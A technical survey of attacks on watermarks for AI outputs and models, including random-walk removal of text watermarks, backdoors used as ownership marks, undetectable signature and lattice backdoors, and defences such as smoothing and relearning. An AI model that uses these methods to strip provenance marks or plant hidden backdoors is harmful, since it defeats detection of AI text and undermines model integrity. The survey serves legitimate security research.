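1/(1 − g) · ln(1/(π_min · ε_dist)).

Here g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of transition probabilities, and π_min is the smallest probability that π gives to any response. In the example, g is 0.95 and π_min is 2^−20, so for ε_dist = 0.001 the expression is about 415. The number of good essays affects the expression only through its logarithm, so a huge set of good responses doesn't by itself make mixing slow.

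The last step uses the low false-alarm rate. The first condition limits the chance of a flag for each fixed response, so it also limits the average over any distribution that doesn't depend on the key, such as the stationary distribution. In the example, the detector flags a random good essay 0.13 per cent of the time. Including the chance that the walk missed a place brings the attack's failure rate to about 0.2 per cent. The attacker has learned nothing about the key, so a stronger cipher or a longer key would not have stopped her.

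The published proof needs a small repair here. The attacker uses the marked response's own quality as the minimum threshold, and the key can affect that quality, so the stationary distribution isn't quite independent of the key. But if quality comes in m grades, there are only m possible thresholds, and summing the chance of a flag over all of them gives at most m × ε_pos, where ε_pos is the false-alarm rate. With ten grades and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, this bound is 1 per cent. A cryptographic watermark has a negligible false-alarm rate, so the repair barely weakens the result.

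### Why proofs of bounded robustness still hold

The watermark in the twenty-word example is provably robust to three changes. A marked essay starts with all 20 of the key's words, so changing any three or fewer leaves at least 17, which is enough for detection. The random walk removes the mark by changing about ten. This is consistent with the robustness proof, which covers only attackers who change at most three words.

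*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* proves a more advanced guarantee of the same kind. For any constant α, its watermark survives edits to about an α⁷ fraction of a binary text, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, if the text has an empirical entropy of at least 8α per bit, plus a fixed amount. At α = 0.1, the text must be very unpredictable, with 0.8 bits of entropy per bit, and the watermark tolerates roughly one edit per ten million bits, far fewer than a long random walk makes.

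In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) prove a limit that doesn't depend on any oracle. If an attacker changes each symbol independently, no sound detector can reliably recognise the result once the share of changed symbols exceeds 1 − 1/q, where q is the size of the alphabet. Replacing every symbol at random changes this share on average, and the result extends the known limit of one half for bits.

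For an alphabet of four symbols, the limit is 75 per cent. Accepting more false alarms doesn't help much, because a detector that flags a fixed fraction c of random strings still misses nearly a fraction 1 − c of the altered ones. Francati and colleagues also construct codes that work at any rate below the limit. But their codewords aren't guaranteed to look random, so these codes alone don't give undetectable outputs.

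A small change to the content can change many of the encoded bits. Francati and colleagues tested the image watermark of Gunn, Zhao and Song and found that cropping and resizing a picture flipped about half of the signs in its latent. The picture looked intact, but the decoder consistently failed to recover the codeword. Attackers usually have to edit text extensively to have the same effect.

### The 2023 experiment

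Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on continuations of news articles written by Llama2-7B, an open language model. The continuations were 200 tokens long by default. They attacked three watermarks: Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list; Unigram, a variant designed to withstand more edits; and EXP, which preserves the model's distribution of outputs. A weaker open model proposed replacements for short passages, and a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) judged the results with help from GPT-3.5.

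| Watermark | Mean z-score before | Mean z-score after | GPT-4 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

A z-score measures how many standard deviations a text's score lies above the average for unmarked text. A detector with a threshold of 1.645 wrongly flags 5 per cent of unmarked texts. The usual thresholds are stricter, at 4 for the green list and 6 for Unigram.

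The last column shows average scores from GPT-4, which compared each text before and after the attack. It gave +1 if it strongly preferred the new text, −1 if it strongly preferred the original and 0 otherwise. The averages are close to zero, but they could hide many small losses because slight preferences counted as 0. Zhang and colleagues also included only texts from which they had removed the mark.

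The weaker model could not have written the texts by itself. When Zhang and colleagues had it write 40 continuations, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama2-7B's version every time. The quality oracle was therefore essential to the attack.

The experiment did not show that the walk reached its stationary distribution. Texts drawn from that distribution would have a mean z-score of about zero under the green list and Unigram watermarks, but the means were about 1.5. In some runs, Zhang and colleagues stopped as soon as the z-score fell below 1.645, which requires information from the detector that the attacker in the theorem doesn't have. When they assumed the attacker had no such information, they stopped after replacing a set share of the words, such as 70 per cent.

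Zhang and colleagues tested an image version of the attack on two watermarks, using pictures from Stable Diffusion XL models. The attack raised the average p-values from below 0.00002 to 0.059 and 0.206, with GPT-4 scores of −0.088 and −0.138. They call these results preliminary because the model that altered the pictures was not much weaker than the ones that made them.

### Does the walk mix in practice?

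Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, doubted that real attackers could satisfy the conditions on mixing and quality. They generated 270 watermarked texts with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using the green list and two watermarks that depend on the meaning of the preceding text, SIR and Adaptive. They used seven kinds of edit, ranging from replacing single words (up to 1,000 steps) to rewriting whole documents (up to 100 steps).

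Nobody can compute the eigenvalue g for a graph of all good essays, so researchers tested mixing indirectly. They took two responses to the same prompt, started a walk from one of them, and asked a language model which of the two each later version came from. If the walk had mixed completely, the judge could only guess. Each test covered about ten versions from one walk, and the judge saw every version twice, with the two originals in opposite orders. A judge that guessed would get every answer right in about one test in a million.

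Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passed 98.84 per cent of 4,555 tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues gave its 53 failures to GPT-4o, which resolved all but four, and o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI, resolved the rest. They then made the task harder by using up to 500 rewritten sentences and the most restrictive prompts, for which the two originals were very similar. Llama failed 13 of these 54 tests, but the stronger models again resolved every failure.

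This is good evidence that the mixing time is longer than the hundreds of steps in these tests. Longer walks may take many hours. The slowest kind of edit took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that an unlimited walk might reach the stationary distribution.

However, an attacker can remove a watermark long before the walk has mixed. The walk only has to lose the features that the detector measures, whereas the judge could use anything that remained of the original. In one example, an essay on space exploration still had a passage about NASA's Artemis programme after 108 rewritten sentences, which made its origin obvious to a human reader, but a watermark in the choice of words could have disappeared by then.

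### Islands of good text

Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether the graph is irreducible. They imagine a story prompt to which both *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would be good answers. Small edits can turn one into the other only by passing through muddled mixtures of the two. A strict quality bar would exclude those mixtures, so the graph of good stories may be disconnected.

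A small number of islands weakens the attack only slightly. Suppose there are N islands, fixed before anyone draws the key, and the walk mixes quickly within each. The attacker then ends at a random point on the island where she started. Summing over all the islands, the chance that the detector flags her output is at most N × ε_pos, where ε_pos is the false-alarm rate. With a thousand islands and a false-alarm rate of 2^−40, this bound is about one in a billion.

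The argument fails if there are as many islands as possible marks. In the story with forty open names, changing a name in just one sentence makes the story inconsistent, so the quality oracle rejects the change. Each of the 2^40 combinations of names is then a separate island, and the bound becomes 1, which is trivial. The watermark survives any number of single-word edits because these edits never change a name throughout the story.

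Larger edits can connect the islands. If P replaces every occurrence of a name at once, the walk can leave its island and the mark disappears. Harel-Canada and colleagues designed one of their edit types for this purpose; it rewrites one sentence and then adjusts the rest of the text to match. They also suggest letting the walk drop briefly below the quality bar.

### Can the attacker judge quality?

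To test the quality oracle, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons between watermarked texts and versions with up to 20 edits. People preferred the original in 441 cases, saw no difference in 341 and preferred the edited version in 13. The researchers then had an automatic judge classify whether each edited text was at least as good as the original.

The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained further on such comparisons, reached an F1 score of 77.4 per cent. (The abstract calls this accuracy, but an F1 score combines precision and recall and isn't the share of correct answers.) About a quarter of the edited texts it approved were worse, according to the human judges. Several reward models that led a public ranking did much worse, including one with a ranking score of 94.3 but an F1 score of only 26.4 per cent.

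These results matter for the theorem's second condition because the proof assumes an exact oracle. Zhang and colleagues mention that one could allow a small loss of quality, but they don't prove a theorem for an oracle that makes mistakes. In a long walk, each bad change that the judge approves stays in the text when the next change is made. A judge that is too strict blocks good changes and may leave the walk stuck.

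### How often removal succeeds

Harel-Canada and colleagues then ran complete attacks, using the best reward model from their comparisons as the quality oracle. They counted a watermark as removed if the detector's score was at most two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. On average, 26.1 per cent of attacks met this criterion. The average rose to 36.4 per cent if the attacker could stop at the lowest score reached during the attack, which requires feedback from the detector.

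Ten volunteers compared 289 of the successful results with the originals, without knowing which was which. They judged only 117 (40.5 per cent) to be at least as good as the originals. Adjusted for these judgments, the average success rate was 10.5 per cent.

The correction also helps explain the contrast with the GPT-4 scores from 2023. An attack counted as a failure if a human slightly preferred the original, whereas a slight preference by GPT-4 counted as 0. The texts in the 2025 study were also about 650 words long, so a detector had more evidence in each.

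The average understates the threat from an attacker who chooses her method well, because it covers 21 combinations of watermark and edit, including some that never worked. After human review, rewriting sentences succeeded about 25 per cent of the time on average across the three watermarks, and 49 per cent of the time against one of them. But no attack that replaced single words removed the Adaptive watermark, and even the best method failed against it more than four times in five. Harel-Canada and colleagues caution that they tested only three watermarks and used few reviewers.

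The experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues show that attackers with the tools of the time often failed to meet the theorem's conditions. Future attackers may meet them, because the experiments used judges from around 2024, and the team accepts that cheap reasoning models or specialised reward models could become accurate enough to guide an attack. The experiments do not test the condition on false alarms or the logic of the proof.

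Zhang and colleagues expected progress in AI to help attackers more than defenders, and they used a thought experiment to explain why. Suppose a prompt has a million good answers, and a user asks for one that also meets an arbitrary mathematical condition that a random text has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting. On average, one good answer qualifies. A model capable enough to find it couldn't hide a watermark in it, because the model would have no other answers to choose from. In November 2023, models couldn't evaluate even the simple hash functions that such a condition would need.

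## Backdoors as watermarks, and how defences disturb them

The random-walk attack on output watermarks works because a prompt usually has many good answers. An input to a classifier usually has only one correct label, so a thief who holds a watermarked classifier has fewer acceptable outputs to choose from. The thief has to identify the labels the owner planted, or override them without knowing which they are.

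### Planting a trigger set and proving ownership

The trigger set in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* is 100 abstract pictures, each with a randomly chosen label such as "automobile". The trainer adds two of these pictures to every training batch, either from the start or after ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, an unmarked model classified 93.4 per cent of test photographs correctly and gave the planted label to 7 of the 100 triggers. A model trained with the triggers from the start classified 93.8 per cent correctly and gave the planted label to all 100 triggers. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the mark lowered accuracy by about a third of a percentage point.

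A perfect match proves ownership only if the owner fixed the list in advance. Otherwise she could show 100 odd pictures to anyone's model, write down its answers and call them planted. She therefore publishes a cryptographic commitment to each picture and label before any dispute. Nobody can read the contents until she opens the commitment, and she can't change them. In a dispute, she opens the commitments, and a judge confirms that the planted labels are wrong and counts how many the suspect model reproduces. With ten classes, an unrelated model matches each label about one time in ten. If the judge requires a match on 93 per cent of the labels, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 65 pictures are enough to keep the chance of such a model passing below 2^−128.

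Each trigger set can be used for only one public proof of ownership, because the proof reveals the triggers and a thief can then retrain his copy on them. The owner can keep several sets in reserve, but embedding too many reduces the model's accuracy. The paper also sketches an interactive proof that convinces a judge without revealing the trigger images.

To test whether the mark could be removed, the researchers fine-tuned marked models with as much data and as many passes over it as in the original training. Models marked from the start kept roughly their full trigger accuracy under all four kinds of fine-tuning. Models marked after training were more fragile. On CIFAR-100, they lost much of the mark when the researchers reset the output layer to random weights and retrained the whole network.

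The accompanying theorem shows that a "strong" backdoor gives an unremovable watermark. A backdoor is strong if any method fast enough to remove it could also turn an arbitrary model into an accurate one in the same time. Whether neural networks have such backdoors is a question for experiment, so the theorem doesn't settle whether other attacks would work.

### Four requirements and a budget

*An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) states two basic requirements for a trigger set. The marked and unmarked models must agree on almost all ordinary test inputs, and the marked model must give the planted label on almost all triggers. Głuch and colleagues also include the thief in their definition.

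Their game between Alice, the owner, and Bob, the thief, has an input distribution D, a correct labelling h and a target error ε below one half. Alice sends Bob the full description of her classifier f and a list x of q queries, and he returns a list y of q labels. Her circuit has size S_A and his has size S_B. Alice has a watermark if four conditions hold:

1. Correctness: err(f) ≤ ε.
2. Uniqueness: some Bob of size S_A, who trains his own model without using f, returns answers with err(x, y) ≤ 2ε.
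3. Unremovability: every Bob of size S_B returns answers with err(x, y) > 2ε.
4. Undetectable queries: every Bob of size S_B has only a small advantage in distinguishing x from q random draws from D.

The factor of 2 allows for chance variation in the number of mistakes. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 ordinary inputs, a model with an error of 1 per cent makes about 10 mistakes and has a less than 1 in 500 chance of making more than 20.

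Uniqueness and unremovability together determine who must have the larger budget. Uniqueness supplies a circuit of size S_A, call it B*, whose answers have an error of at most 2ε. If S_B were at least S_A, unremovability would cover B* too, and its answers would need an error above 2ε. Both can't be true, so

S_B < S_A.

A thief with the owner's resources can train his own model, as B* does, and no mark in her model can affect his. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* excludes the same case by limiting the thief's running time. A backdoor watermark can therefore protect the owner only against people who want to avoid training their own model.

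The abstract pictures fail the fourth condition. They look nothing like photographs of cars and animals, so a simple filter can catch them. A careful owner therefore needs triggers that resemble ordinary data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors as a threat. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier, then sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the loan amount. A model's owner could use the same mechanism as a watermark to recognise her model.

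In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains the classifier and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite label.

Their construction for black-box access, where an observer can only query the model, uses a digital signature. It reads every input as three parts: a string w, a single bit y and a string σ. If h is the original classifier, with labels 1 and −1, the new one is

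h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The key holder picks the label she wants, signs it together with w, and writes the signature into the input. An n-bit signature changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. In a photograph, these could be the lowest bits of a few hundred colour values, a change nobody would notice. Without the signing key, no efficient adversary can find even one input on which h̃ and h differ. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help him make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist.

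However, a thief who holds the model can inspect it and may find the part that verifies signatures. He can then run this verifier on each query to recognise Alice's test, or remove it to recover the original classifier.

Fine-tuning alone might not help the thief. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into an equivalent one that gradient descent, the standard training method, can't change. The new network runs three copies of the old one and outputs their majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same. Every derivative is therefore zero, and training never changes the weights. But a thief who notices the three copies can keep one and discard the others, so surviving fine-tuning is a much weaker property than unremovability.

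For white-box access, where the observer has the whole model, the researchers hide the backdoor in the randomness of training. They use a method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of the form

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and the shifts bᵢ uniformly, then learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws gᵢ from a different distribution that makes each gᵢ's inner product with a secret vector s very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. A cosine of 0.81 becomes about −0.81, and because every term changes sign, the label flips too.

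Telling these vectors from honest ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. An efficient adversary with all the weights and the training data therefore can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. But anyone who sees an input both before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get s, and so copy the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be both undetectable in this strong sense and impossible to copy.

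Even an undetectable backdoor may be easy to remove. Suppose a thief has an efficient cleaning procedure that leaves honestly trained models accurate. It must leave the backdoored model accurate too, because otherwise he could detect the backdoor by cleaning the model and measuring its accuracy. He can therefore safely clean every model he steals. With random features, for example, he can draw fresh vectors gᵢ, which have no special relation to s, and fit new weights to the stolen model's answers on ordinary inputs.

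The construction also makes adversarial robustness hard to verify. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If that method can be backdoored undetectably, a dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier that passes every efficient test a robust one would pass, yet has an adversarial example close to every input. The customer can't rule this out by inspecting the model, so she can only try to neutralise a possible backdoor without looking for it.

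### Smoothing away the trigger

Randomised smoothing replaces a model's output at x with an average or majority vote over noisy copies of x, so that nearby inputs get similar outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this holds for any classifier, and that accuracy falls only slightly if the correct labelling and the input distribution are smooth enough. Suppose the trigger contains a 512-bit signature and the noise flips 1 per cent of the bits. The signature then stays intact in at most 0.6 per cent of the copies, so the trigger has almost no influence on the vote.

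The noise has to be larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An owner who knows the noise level can protect her signature with an error-correcting code. The thief then has to add more noise, which eventually ruins the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

A hostile trainer can also plant the wrong label in a whole region around each trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that smoothing assumes the model is right at most points near the input. The trainer can violate this assumption at inputs of her choice without noticeably lowering average accuracy. If the model labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies of a stop sign "speed limit", smoothing gives the stop sign that label too.

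### Asking the model somewhere else

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues get around the corrupted region by querying the model at points that follow the distribution of ordinary data, where the model is known to be accurate. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user draws a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. All three calls are right about 61 per cent of the time, so the majority answer from 101 repetitions is wrong only about 1 per cent of the time, even if the user doesn't know where the program errs.

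The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the correct labels are close to a linear function of the input:

1. Given an input x*, draw two points that lie on a line with x*, in such a way that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the input space.
2. Get the model's answers at both points and extend the straight line through them to x*.
3. Repeat this several times and take the median.

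Suppose the correct rule is 2x + 1 and the owner has planted the answer 0 at x* = 3. If the model answers 11 at x = 5 and 19 at x = 9, the line through those two points gives 7 at x = 3, which is correct. The planted answer has no effect because no one queries the model at x = 3.

This procedure uses no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the input dimension n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. However, extending the line magnifies errors by a factor of order n. A refined version reduces this factor to about n^0.9 if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

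For some tasks with yes-or-no labels, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can rebuild the whole classifier. The method applies when a few large Fourier coefficients nearly determine the correct labelling, as they do for shallow decision trees. An algorithm queries the suspect model to find the large coefficients, then estimates their values from fresh labelled examples. The owner can't hide a large coefficient without making her model inaccurate, so the rebuilt classifier hardly depends on anything she planted. For some of these functions, the method is more efficient than training from scratch, so the strong backdoors that *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* assumes can't exist for them.

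A thief can use these methods just as well as an honest customer. But he has to know in advance that the task has the right structure, and image recognition isn't known to have it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models in the future.

### Who chooses the trigger

Bob can also try to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with a game:

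1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and a classifier f from a known class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second classifier f* from the class. It must give x* a different label from f, but may disagree with f on at most a share β of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

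The defender can succeed by relearning the task from the model he receives. He uses the model to label m − 1 random inputs, predicts the label of the suspicious input from these examples, and compares his prediction with the model's label. For a class of VC dimension d, a known method makes these predictions with an error of at most d/m, which is 1 per cent when d = 10 and m = 1,000. If β is one in 100,000, the chance that the examples include an altered label is below 1 per cent. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh examples and takes a majority vote.

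Christiano and colleagues prove that this is essentially optimal for a defender with unlimited computing power. His best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 minus a quantity proportional to dβ, or one half, whichever is larger. This result depends on the trigger x* being random. If the attacker could choose x*, she could present the altered classifier as the original and vice versa, and the defender could not tell which was which.

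When defenders have limited computing power, the VC dimension no longer determines whether a class can be defended. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but the converse is false. The class of all polynomial-size circuits cannot be defended efficiently if secure program obfuscation exists, meaning a way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. Polynomial-size decision trees, by contrast, can be defended in the time it takes to evaluate one tree when inputs are uniformly distributed.

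The table compares this game with the other two models. When a backdoor serves as a watermark, the owner plants it and the thief defends against it.

| Model | Who chooses the distribution | Who chooses the suspicious input | What the defender has | What the defender must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Attacker | Chance, from that distribution | Full description of the model | Recognise the trigger |
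| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Nature, within a known family | Attacker | Answers to queries, sometimes labelled examples | Give an accurate answer that hardly depends on the tampering |
| Głuch and colleagues | The task, outside either party's control | Owner | Full description of the model | Answer with an error of at most 2ε, or recognise the queries |

Głuch and colleagues regard their definitions and those of Christiano and colleagues as incomparable, because letting the attacker choose the distribution makes defence harder, while drawing the trigger at random makes it easier. The game still shows how a defender could detect an owner's backdoor. Suppose Alice, the owner, draws her triggers from ordinary data and plants wrong labels on them. The queries alone look ordinary, but Bob also has her model. If the class has a low VC dimension and the planted errors are rare, he can relearn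 the task from the model's answers and notice that the planted labels don't fit. This takes several rounds of learning, which he may not be able to complete if his budget is much smaller than hers.

### What adversarial training does to a trigger

Adversarial training is the most common practical way to improve adversarial robustness. The trainer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current model and trains the model to label them correctly. A limit of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

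Suppose a trigger is an ordinary picture with a faint pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. A model that is robust at that picture to changes of up to 8/255 has to give it the same label with and without the pattern, so it can't give the planted answer. A bright square in the corner changes some pixel values by much more than 8, and an abstract picture isn't close to any photograph, so a model can be robust at every photograph and still give the planted answer to these triggers.

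Experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), ordinary training on a set with 5 per cent corrupted examples produced a backdoor that worked every time. With adversarial training, the backdoor worked in at most 5 per cent of cases at every level of corruption tested. Adversarial training also raised the model's error on its training set, from 1 to 7 per cent when 5 per cent of the examples were corrupted. An owner who planted a watermark this way would lose it if she also trained the model to be robust.

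A year earlier, Weng and colleagues (2020) had reported the opposite, that adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to backdoors. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also found this on CIFAR-10. With the usual kind of limit on how much training images could be changed, backdoor attacks succeeded more often as the limit rose to 12/255. A plausible explanation is that a robust model relies less on faint details and more on conspicuous ones, such as a bright trigger. But the paper also found that adversarial training can protect against backdoors, depending on which changes the model is trained to resist.

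Newer backdoors have survived adversarial training too. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested an attack called Grond on CIFAR-10 with three network architectures. Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on adversarial examples but did not reduce the backdoor's success rate. This result is hard to explain with the argument from distance, because Grond's trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training doesn't make a model robust at every input, and the backdoor may exploit the remaining weaknesses.

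*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) used pictures from an unrelated class as triggers and trained both poisoned and clean models adversarially, at limits of 4/255 and 8/255 with attacks of 3 and 10 steps. The poisoned models gave triggers the planted label about as often as they classified ordinary pictures correctly, while clean models did so only at chance level. This fits the argument from distance and suggests that a trigger set of abstract pictures would also survive adversarial training. But many poisoned models also tended to give the planted label to other unrelated pictures. A thief could therefore look for the planted class by feeding in random unrelated pictures and checking whether the model assigns too many of them to one class.

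Searching for adversarial examples is a less reliable way to find a planted class. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) ran standard attacks on backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The backdoor region was far from most inputs, so an attack that accepted any error could easily miss it. Attacks aimed at the backdoor's target class often succeeded in many settings, but they may have exploited weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. A thief who finds no adversarial examples leading to a particular class therefore can't conclude that his copy has no watermark.

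The watermark also interferes with the defence. Szyller and Asokan studied combinations of protections in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) and found that adversarial training and model watermarking conflict, even though the watermark stays easy to verify. To reduce the conflict, *Elevating Defenses* (2023) proposes also using adversarial training to make the triggers, so that they resemble the adversarial examples already in the training set.

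Owners need to test separately whether a trigger is unique, because models can have triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for such natural backdoors in five adversarially trained networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In the networks with small robustness limits, one search method consistently found natural backdoors that worked more than 70 per cent of the time. Stronger adversarial training helped unevenly. In one search, the success rate dropped to 20 per cent for a network trained at a limit of 1.0, but was 60 per cent at a limit of 3.0, on a scale that measures the total change to the picture. An owner whose trigger happens to resemble a natural one could wrongly accuse an independent developer. Szyller and Asokan saw this kind of false accusation in a simulated ownership check, which flagged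 a model trained on a separate part of CIFAR-10.

Most of these studies measure how often a backdoor works after training on poisoned data. A thief would instead start from a finished model and try to clean it with as little effort as possible. The results also depend on the trigger and on which changes the defence covers, so none of the studies shows whether a better watermark or a better defence exists for the same task. Głuch and colleagues address this question by comparing every strategy that fits within a given circuit size.

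## Every classification task has a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

Głuch and colleagues presented their comparison at NeurIPS in 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. They prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of a backdoor watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. A transferable attack is a set of queries that look like ordinary data but cause every model within a stated budget to make errors. Earlier work had mostly considered only a trade-off between watermarks and defences. The paper states the theorem both informally and formally, and the formal version, which gives explicit constants, is much weaker.

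### Tasks, defences and attacks

A learning task is a probability distribution over pairs (D, h), where D is an input distribution and h is the correct labelling. With threshold classifiers, for example, the cut-off t is drawn at random, and both parties then get labelled examples but not t. If t were fixed in advance, some circuit for Bob would have it built in and would have nothing to learn.

A task is learnable with error ε, confidence 1 − δ and size S if some circuit of at most S gates has probability at least 1 − δ of turning examples into a classifier f with err(f) ≤ ε.

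In a watermark, Alice trains the model and Bob answers her queries. In an adversarial defence, Bob trains the model f and sends it to Alice, who studies it and replies with a list x of q queries. Bob then outputs one bit b for the whole list, where b = 1 means "this is an attack". He has a defence if three conditions hold:

1. Correctness: err(f) ≤ ε with high probability.
2. Completeness: if x consists of random draws from D, then b = 0 with at least a stated probability.
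3. Soundness: for every Alice within her budget, the probability that err(x, f(x)) > 7ε and b = 0 is below a stated limit.

Completeness rules out a defender who flags everything. Soundness only requires Bob to catch attacks that push his model's error above 7ε, so if ε is 1 per cent, he may ignore queries on which the model errs 6 per cent of the time. The formal theorem allows any ε below one half, but it is trivial when ε is at least one seventh. Error can't exceed 100 per cent, so no attack can then push it above 7ε, and a Bob who never flags anything meets all three conditions.

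In a transferable attack, Alice sends queries without seeing any model. Two conditions must hold for every Bob within his budget:

1. Transferability: his answers y satisfy err(x, y) > 2ε with at least a stated probability.
2. Undetectable queries: he can barely distinguish x from q random draws from D.

Bob's budget must also be large enough to learn an accurate model, since otherwise his mistakes would prove nothing.

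Inputs that are hard for all small circuits were known long before transferable attacks. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove that if computing a function on all n-bit inputs takes at least 27ns gates, and n is large enough, there is a list of 9s inputs on which every circuit of size s gets at least one sixth wrong. They call such a list an anti-checker. A transferable attack also requires that the inputs look like ordinary data and that the function be learnable from examples.

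### The game between markers and removers

The proof sets up a game in which Alice tries to watermark a model and Bob tries to defeat the watermark. Each player can choose any circuit of at most T gates with the required inputs and outputs. Alice's circuit takes labelled examples and outputs a classifier f and queries x. Bob's takes f, x and his own examples, and outputs answers y and a bit b.

In half of the rounds Bob receives the queries Alice planted, and in the other half he receives ordinary data. His payoff is

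½ · Pr[err(f) > ε, or err(x, y) ≤ 2ε, or b = 1] for planted queries

plus

½ · Pr[err(f) > ε, or both err(x, y) ≤ 2ε and b = 0] for ordinary data.

Bob therefore wins any round in which Alice's model is inaccurate. If her model is accurate, he wins on planted queries by either answering well or raising the alarm, and on ordinary data by answering well without raising the alarm. If there were no ordinary data, he could win every round by always raising the alarm, but with ordinary data included, that policy wins only the planted half.

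Alice wants to make the payoff small and Bob wants to make it large. Both may choose their circuits at random. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, each has an optimal strategy for doing so, and neither loses by revealing it in advance. The payoff when both play optimally is the value of the game. Bob can always get about one half by copying f's answers and tossing a coin for b, so the value lies between about one half and 1. Głuch and colleagues set a threshold of 19/24, or about 0.79, and their proof builds a defence from Bob's strategy if the value is above it and uses Alice's strategy if the value is below.

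### Where the square root comes from

An optimal strategy may have to mix a huge number of circuits. With T = 1,000, each gate is one of three types and takes its two inputs from at most 1,000 places, so there are up to 3,000,000^1000 circuits, a number with 6,478 digits. No circuit of reasonable size could store a probability for each of them.

Lipton and Young show that a short list is nearly as good. Suppose the opponent has N possible moves and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Then a player can come within η of the optimum by choosing uniformly from a list of k moves, provided that

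k ≥ ln N / (2η²).

This can be shown by drawing a list of k moves at random from the optimal strategy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the list's average payoff against one fixed opposing move is worse than the value by η or more with probability at most e^(−2kη²). If k exceeds ln N / (2η²), that probability is below 1/N, so the expected number of the N opposing moves that beat the list by this margin is below 1. Some list must therefore exist that no opposing move beats by this margin.

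The length of the list depends on ln N, which is on the order of T log T for T-gate circuits, so the list has about T log T circuits of T gates each. Each round uses only one of them, chosen at random, but a circuit's wiring is fixed, so the circuit that implements the strategy must contain them all. Including the gates that select one, the near-optimal strategy needs on the order of T² log² T gates.

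If this larger budget is S, then T is on the order of √S / log S. This is the theorem's gap between the T gates available to the parties in the game and the S gates available to the near-optimal strategies against them. The argument doesn't rule out a construction that needs fewer than S gates.

The hidden constants are large. Głuch and colleagues take η = 1/32, so k has to be 512 ln N. For T = 1,000, ln N is about 14,900, so the list needs about 7.6 million circuits, or about 7.6 billion gates in total, whereas T² is only a million.

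The formal theorem also requires the task to be learnable with O(√S / log S) gates, whereas the informal version allows S gates. The description of the model and all the queries must fit into the smaller budget too, so that someone who steals the model can at least read it.

### A high value gives a defence

Suppose the value is at least 19/24. Bob's near-optimal strategy then does well against every Alice with T gates, and he turns it into a defence:

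1. He trains his own classifier f, which has error at most ε with probability at least 47/48.
2. He sends f to the attacker and receives the queries x.
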